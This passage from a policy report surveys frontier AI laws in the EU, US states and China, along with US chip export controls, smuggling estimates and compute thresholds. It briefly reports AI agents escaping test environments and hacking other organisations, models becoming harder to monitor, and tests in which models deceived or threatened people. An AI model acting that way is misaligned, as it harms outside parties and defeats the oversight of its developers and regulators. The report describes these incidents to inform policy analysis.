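Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. The British and American institutes cannot demand access. American states and China also have binding rules. Most of these laws require companies to document and report how they handle danger, and few let anyone stop a company from building a dangerous model.

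### What the European Union requires

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter places extra duties on developers of the most capable models because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from frontier capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

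*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to test their models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers among the risks.

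Because these duties are broad, independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how a company can fulfil them. The Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier needs. The company must also estimate when its models will reach a higher tier than any of its existing models. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model in Europe, and carry out a full risk assessment before the release.

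Measure 4.2 of the code comes close to the promise that companies made in Seoul. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company still chooses the criteria for "acceptable", but it must justify them to an office that can investigate.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the Act and, like any company that hasn't signed, must show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

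The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the European market. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls withdrawal a "request", but its *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that ignores it. The fine can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also offer its own way to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. This would give the company's safety promise legal force it lacked in the voluntary system.

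### What Europe postponed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act six days before the AI Office gained these powers. It postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI, which the Act defines by its sensitive use, not by how powerful the model is. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots.

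One practical reason was that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies would need, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They did not publish the first standard until October 2026.

The postponement did not change the duties for frontier models, so it has little bearing on the danger that Critch and Yudkowsky discussed. It has some relevance to large disasters, because the high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in power, transport and other critical infrastructure. Someone who reads that Europe has delayed its AI law could easily assume, wrongly, that its rules on loss of control were delayed too.

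The 2024 Act already contained two delays that do affect frontier models. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The year without fines mattered more, because companies released many stronger models during it.

The amendment also tightened some rules by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Not all critics of the amendment want stricter rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

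### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. On 24 August, the Office used the mildest of those powers by sending model developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers.

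During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early December the Commission had not announced a fine under these rules or taken a frontier model off the market.

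The companies may have a good defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, and the code covers a model's whole life, including before release.

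That argument is strongest when a company eventually sells the model in Europe. If a company used its most powerful system only internally, perhaps to design the next one, the Commission would have a much weaker claim to authority over it. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because the most capable system may be one that nobody outside the company is allowed to use.

The AI Office also has few staff. When the code came out, the experts who led the work on its safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff but no law to enforce.

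With so few staff, the office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to develop ways to check developers' claims about computing use and test results, and to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Using those powers would strain relations with the United States, because the Trump administration increasingly attacks European digital rules, as Tech Policy Press notes.

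### From a federal order to a California law

The United States began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not give officials the power to block a model. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

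In August 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit. The state attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, and a developer whose violation caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

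OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Supporters replied that new dangers were likely to appear first in the largest models. Both arguments have some merit, but Newsom's supports covering more models, and his veto left California without a rule for any of them.

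Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended making developers more open about their safety practices. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law kept the written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown capability, the audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must warn an authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

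SB 53 reaches further than the European rules in one respect. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so a company can't avoid that duty by not releasing its best model. But California officials have much less power than European ones to act on what they learn.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so vague wording in a framework becomes a legal problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

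### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, like California's bill, lost its ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 included the ban and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

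The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the state has opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

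Illinois has adopted one of the duties that California dropped. Its SB 315 became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047. Auditors could discover that a company ignores its own framework, which the public and state officials cannot easily tell from the published text.

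### The campaign to override the states

Many technology companies and Republican politicians want a single national rule instead of state laws, or no rule at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and it was clear that he would lose. Some senators objected mainly because it threatened state laws on child safety or the protection of musicians' voices. So the vote shows that Congress would not cancel state laws without offering something in exchange, but it is little evidence of what senators thought of rules for frontier models.

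Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force a year later, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may have made other states more cautious.

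### Two proposals for a federal law

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Apart from the executive measures of June 2026, federal action has mostly consisted of proposals for Congress to consider, and two from the autumn of 2026 show how widely they differ.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model, but only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No American state can block a model under its frontier AI law. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the company called the wording on state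 laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The court test matters because it determines who bears the burden of proof, and that side will usually lose when scientists can neither confirm nor rule out a danger. METR, for example, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low but found the company's evidence inadequate. If a developer needed a licence, that finding might be enough to refuse one. Under the leaked draft, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. METR's findings come nowhere near proving that, so the release would go ahead.

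Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the opposite kind of bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would enact much of what MIRI wants from a treaty, but only within the United States. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that its definitions would cover existing systems. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

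The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That improves the chances of some federal law. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill that Trump would accept might well cancel state laws.

### China's filing rules

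Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to assess the security of any service that is offered to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, and to file the service with the authorities. Officials call this filing, but it works much like a licence because they test services and can hold them back from release. They can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

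However, the officials are mostly looking for other dangers. The technical standard that companies use to prepare for filing lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass the tests for all of these and still be able to escape its developer's control. The rules also exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train any model it wants if it keeps the model private.

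The filing system is valuable for catastrophic risk mainly because the government could add tests for hacking or loss of control to it without creating a new agency. The government already has the staff and procedures, and companies are used to waiting for approval. Western governments would have to build much of this from scratch.

China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If officials adopt these standards and apply them to training, they could end the exemption for research.

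### Which laws can stop a model

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026. It includes the revoked federal order and the vetoed California bill to show what politicians removed.

| Law | Who is covered | Can it stop a model? | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, frontier duties | Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Yes, on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
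| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | No | None set in the order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
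| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No | Civil penalties | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Yes, as a public service | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

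The authorities in Brussels and Beijing can use these rules to keep a model from their own public, but not to stop a company from training it or using it internally. A Californian company that lost the European market would lose a great deal of money but could continue its research. Withdrawing an open-weight model is even less effective, because people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

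A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in enough to cover the largest European fine, $1.5 billion, in eleven days, and California's $1 million fine in about eleven minutes. A month's lead over competitors must be worth far more than $1 million to such a company, so California's fine alone would not stop it from racing. The fine may still persuade a company to file a report on time, since filing costs so little.

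### Retreat or growth

This history can be read as a retreat. Trump revoked the federal order, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only in a weaker form, and the EU postponed a large part of its law. Over the same years, the summits stopped mentioning catastrophic harm in their declarations.

In February 2025, when governments met in Paris, no developer in the United States or the European Union yet had a legal duty to assess or report the catastrophic risks of a frontier model. By January 2027 the EU, California, New York and Illinois will all impose such duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to manage risks, although its fines are tiny. The record on binding rules has therefore improved a good deal since Biden's order was revoked.

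The two trends are compatible because they took place in different institutions. Presidents and ministers wrote the summit texts and Executive Order 14110, which a new government could drop immediately. Legislatures passed the new laws, which only another vote or a court ruling can remove. Laws also arrived faster than treaties usually do. California went from introducing SB 1047 to enforcing SB 53 in less than two years, compared with six years for the Montreal Protocol. The EU, however, needed more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal to its first powers over frontier models.

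The legislatures of California and New York both voted to ban the release of unreasonably risky models, but the governors accepted reporting duties without the ban. Lobbying partly explains this, since companies have much less to fear from these duties than from a judge who can stop a launch.

Starting with disclosure is also defensible. There is no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous, and a court applying "unreasonable risk" in 2026 would have had to rely on experts who disagree. Published frameworks, incident reports and audits give legislators evidence for writing a better rule later. Illinois's audits suggest that disclosure laws can become stronger over time.

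But that sequence works only if the next round of legislation comes before the dangerous models do. Until then, officials who receive a report may be able to do very little about it. If a company told California that one of its models had escaped, state officials could fine the company if the report was late, but SB 53 would not give them the power to order a shutdown.

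## Control of chips and computing power

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a developer that already has a model or is about to release one. A government that controls chips can act earlier, because a company without enough of them can't train a frontier model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike most measures, these rules limit what some developers can build. But the US government adopted them to stay ahead of China, and they don't limit what American companies can train.

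### Why chips looked like the best lever

Researchers call this approach compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for it. Large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips, but it is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a few firms dominate the crucial steps of production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

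This concentration makes the weakest-link problem easier. If three suppliers, each 90 percent reliable, could impose a limit by refusing to sell, the limit would hold 73 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent if it depended on twelve equally reliable developers. But suppliers can't impose a limit this way on a developer that already owns enough chips or can get them elsewhere.

### Four years of American controls

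The first rule, in October 2022, covered all chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, a stronger chip of the same generation, but so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for them. The US government eased the restriction in July, and then the Chinese government restricted imports.

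The Biden administration's last and most ambitious measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a global tiered licensing system with new controls on the weights of certain models. The rule would have come close to worldwide compute governance, though run by a single country. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

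In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out the new policy of reviewing each application separately. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official overseeing the bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster. By May 2026 the bureau had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records do not confirm that any had been delivered.

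By the summer, Beijing was restricting the legal trade more than Washington. In August it admitted a limited number of H200s but made companies keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

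Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use foreign data centres until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect.

| Subject | American position in early December 2026 |
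|---|---|
| H200 and similar chips for China | Case-by-case licences since January, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, for China | Restricted; Congress may write the restriction into law for at least 18 months |
| Data centres abroad serving Chinese companies | Licence required above a set amount of computing power |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence required, with an exception for many American-owned users |
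| Chips for Chinese companies inside the United States | No general ban on sales |
| Model weights | The bureau has rescinded the 2025 control |

The set amount for foreign data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. At the speed used earlier to check a treaty limit, these chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company that obeyed the rule and could not get a licence would therefore find it very hard to train a frontier model on chips rented at one site.

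Chip controls do well on binding force and speed, since the Commerce Department can change them within days, but for the same reason they do badly on durability. Within nine months, the US government restricted the H20, released it, and then licensed a much stronger chip. Congress may make reversals harder. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects three such measures to pass by the end of the year.

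### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. In the earlier treaty example, a register that missed only 1 percent of one country's chips left enough unregistered for a large secret training run.

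Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. For exports, it added up cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For sales in China, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely number of chips each one sold, and allowed for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave a median of 700,000.

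The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent is detected, with a median of 25 percent. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be one million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent.

Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they are not fully independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the same model for its dealer estimate.

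Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the largest criminal case, it would have bought the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. This estimate covers only one route, so it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand but can't confirm that total.

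In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth arrived. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations in Epoch AI's database. Smuggling is profitable because chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. At those prices, officials would have to seize between a third and a half of all shipments before a smuggler lost money, leaving aside the risk of prison.

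The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed reportedly bought at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. McGuire writes that Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money when it became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023. McGuire also writes that it kept receiving chips through other firms after Nvidia reportedly put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025.

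Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang did not give a number. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), denies believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips and says that "no company alone can stop smuggling". McGuire concludes that governments should not leave enforcement to the seller.

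Some of this leakage occurs because the controls are one-sided. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so dealers can advertise them openly. If Beijing had agreed to a shared limit, it could outlaw that market and prosecute the dealers, which American officials cannot do.

### What China can make itself

Controlling chips also becomes less effective if China can supply itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping the controls, puts the figure at 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if Huawei makes many more chips than most analysts expect.

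SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's factories. It calculates that if they devoted all their advanced capacity to processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI chip's computing, they could make tens of millions a year. The forecasts are compatible because a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as Huawei's main bottleneck.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. If Patel's forecast is right, this leverage should therefore last long enough. It is much less likely to last until 2040, Erdil's median date, and the controls give China a strong reason to end its dependence sooner.

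### Thresholds that age

Chip controls limit who can train a large model. A training-compute threshold determines which models a rule covers. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Regulators use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

But a fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months. If h is the halving time in months, a capability that takes C operations today will take C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. With an eight-month halving time, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two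 years.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei informally guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency was improving faster, by about fourfold a year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every six months.

| Halving time | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (fast end of the 2024 range) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
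| 6 months (Amodei's guess) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 8 months (2024 central estimate) | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months (slow end of the 2024 range) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

The table may overstate how soon a small laboratory could build what only a large one can build today. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the efficiency gains appear mainly at large scale and that progress for small models has been far slower.

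Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to watch many more developers. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, or just over sixfold in two years. If regulators cut the threshold to an eighth over those two years to keep up with better algorithms, the new chips sold in three months could perform about 50 times as many training runs of threshold size as before.

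### What the count leaves out

A count of training operations also misses improvements made after training. Models can now solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. A thousand attempts at a problem, at a million tokens each, would therefore use about 2 × 10^20 operations, or two millionths of 10^26. Chip controls still help, because running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of hardware. But a control based on arithmetic speed can miss the chips that are best at this work, as the H20 shows.

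Distributed training makes the hardware harder to find. Each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges results with the others, so a developer doesn't need one enormous data centre. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model this way across three continents, but with only about 6 × 10^22 operations. The November rule treats data centres that pool their work as a single data centre, though officials would first have to discover that they were linked.

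Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can learn cheaply what the stronger one learned at great expense, and its training may use far fewer operations than the threshold. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because the American company's own chips produce the answers.

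### How much time a pause by the leaders would buy

Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so they provide a rough test of Yudkowsky's argument that restraint by the leading AI developers would only delay disaster.

Open-weight models now trail the leaders by much less than the two years Yudkowsky guessed in 2022. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and the best American one about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, which matters more for catastrophic risk than an average of many benchmarks. The leading laboratories also have stronger models they haven't released, so open models are further behind the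 best models that exist.

These gaps don't show how fast the followers would move alone. Suppose the leaders are 12 months from a dangerous capability and stop today. If open developers three months behind advanced at the leaders' old pace, they would reach it in 15 months, and the pause would have gained three months. But the followers now have stronger models to distil and copy, which they would no longer have once they caught up. If they caught up in three months and then advanced at half the old pace, they would need 27 months in total, and the pause would have gained 15.

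Even 15 months is less than half the three-year delay that would let a treaty negotiated at the Montreal Protocol's pace take effect before 2030, so Yudkowsky was right that a pause by today's leaders would not be enough. Chip controls could make the pause last longer by slowing the followers' training and experiments, and this may be their most useful role in a pivotal process.

### National controls or shared ones

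So far, though, American politicians have tightened the controls to keep racing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). At Huang's hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, said "sitting this race out is not an option". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wanted both to keep chips from China's military and to rein in AI development at home (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

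In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer safety precautions when a rival is close behind, so a larger American lead could make the race safer. But the export rules don't require American companies to use the lead for safety. They also give China a reason to suspect that any American proposal for restraint is another attempt to hold it back, which makes cooperation in an assurance game harder.

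On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The commerce ministry says one aim of the restrictions is to prevent misuse.

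The draft could become important because Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models. If officials used it to hold back a model that could help build a biological weapon, they would prevent access that American chip controls can't. The United States has just repealed its only export control on model weights.

Rivals have coordinated export controls before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. The United States and China could agree to keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models from third parties. But the nuclear export rules did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals, and the most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, which would be writing the rules.

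The United States could also offer China more chips in exchange for limits on both sides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also negotiates with China on AI. But the H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing may not give up much for American chips, even if its companies want them badly. China would also expect inspectors to count American chips. According to Epoch AI's customs data, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States.

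## Whether demonstrations of danger moved governments

Governments could have used chip controls, laws and inspections much more firmly than they did. Critch expected them to become willing to do so once AI companies showed influential outsiders dangerous capabilities that those outsiders had thought impossible. Four episodes since 2022 allow a rough test of that expectation.

Economists would call this an event study. They measure what changed soon after a sudden piece of news and subtract what would probably have happened anyway. The method works well for share prices, which respond within minutes to thousands of separate announcements. Governments take months to respond, and elections and lobbying affect them in the meantime, so estimating what would have happened anyway is largely guesswork.

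| Episode | What outsiders saw | What the US government did next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Surprisingly able AI, then expert warnings of extinction | Biden's executive order of October 2023 | 11 months from ChatGPT |
| Warnings of 2024 and 2025 | Tests in which models deceived or threatened people | Revoked Biden's order and tried to stop state laws | Not a response to the tests |
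| DeepSeek's R1 | A Chinese model close to the best American ones | Called for winning the race, then tightened chip controls | One week, then under three months |
| Claude Mythos | A model that finds software flaws experts had missed | Sought early access to models, then forced two off the market | About two months |

### The burst of activity in 2023

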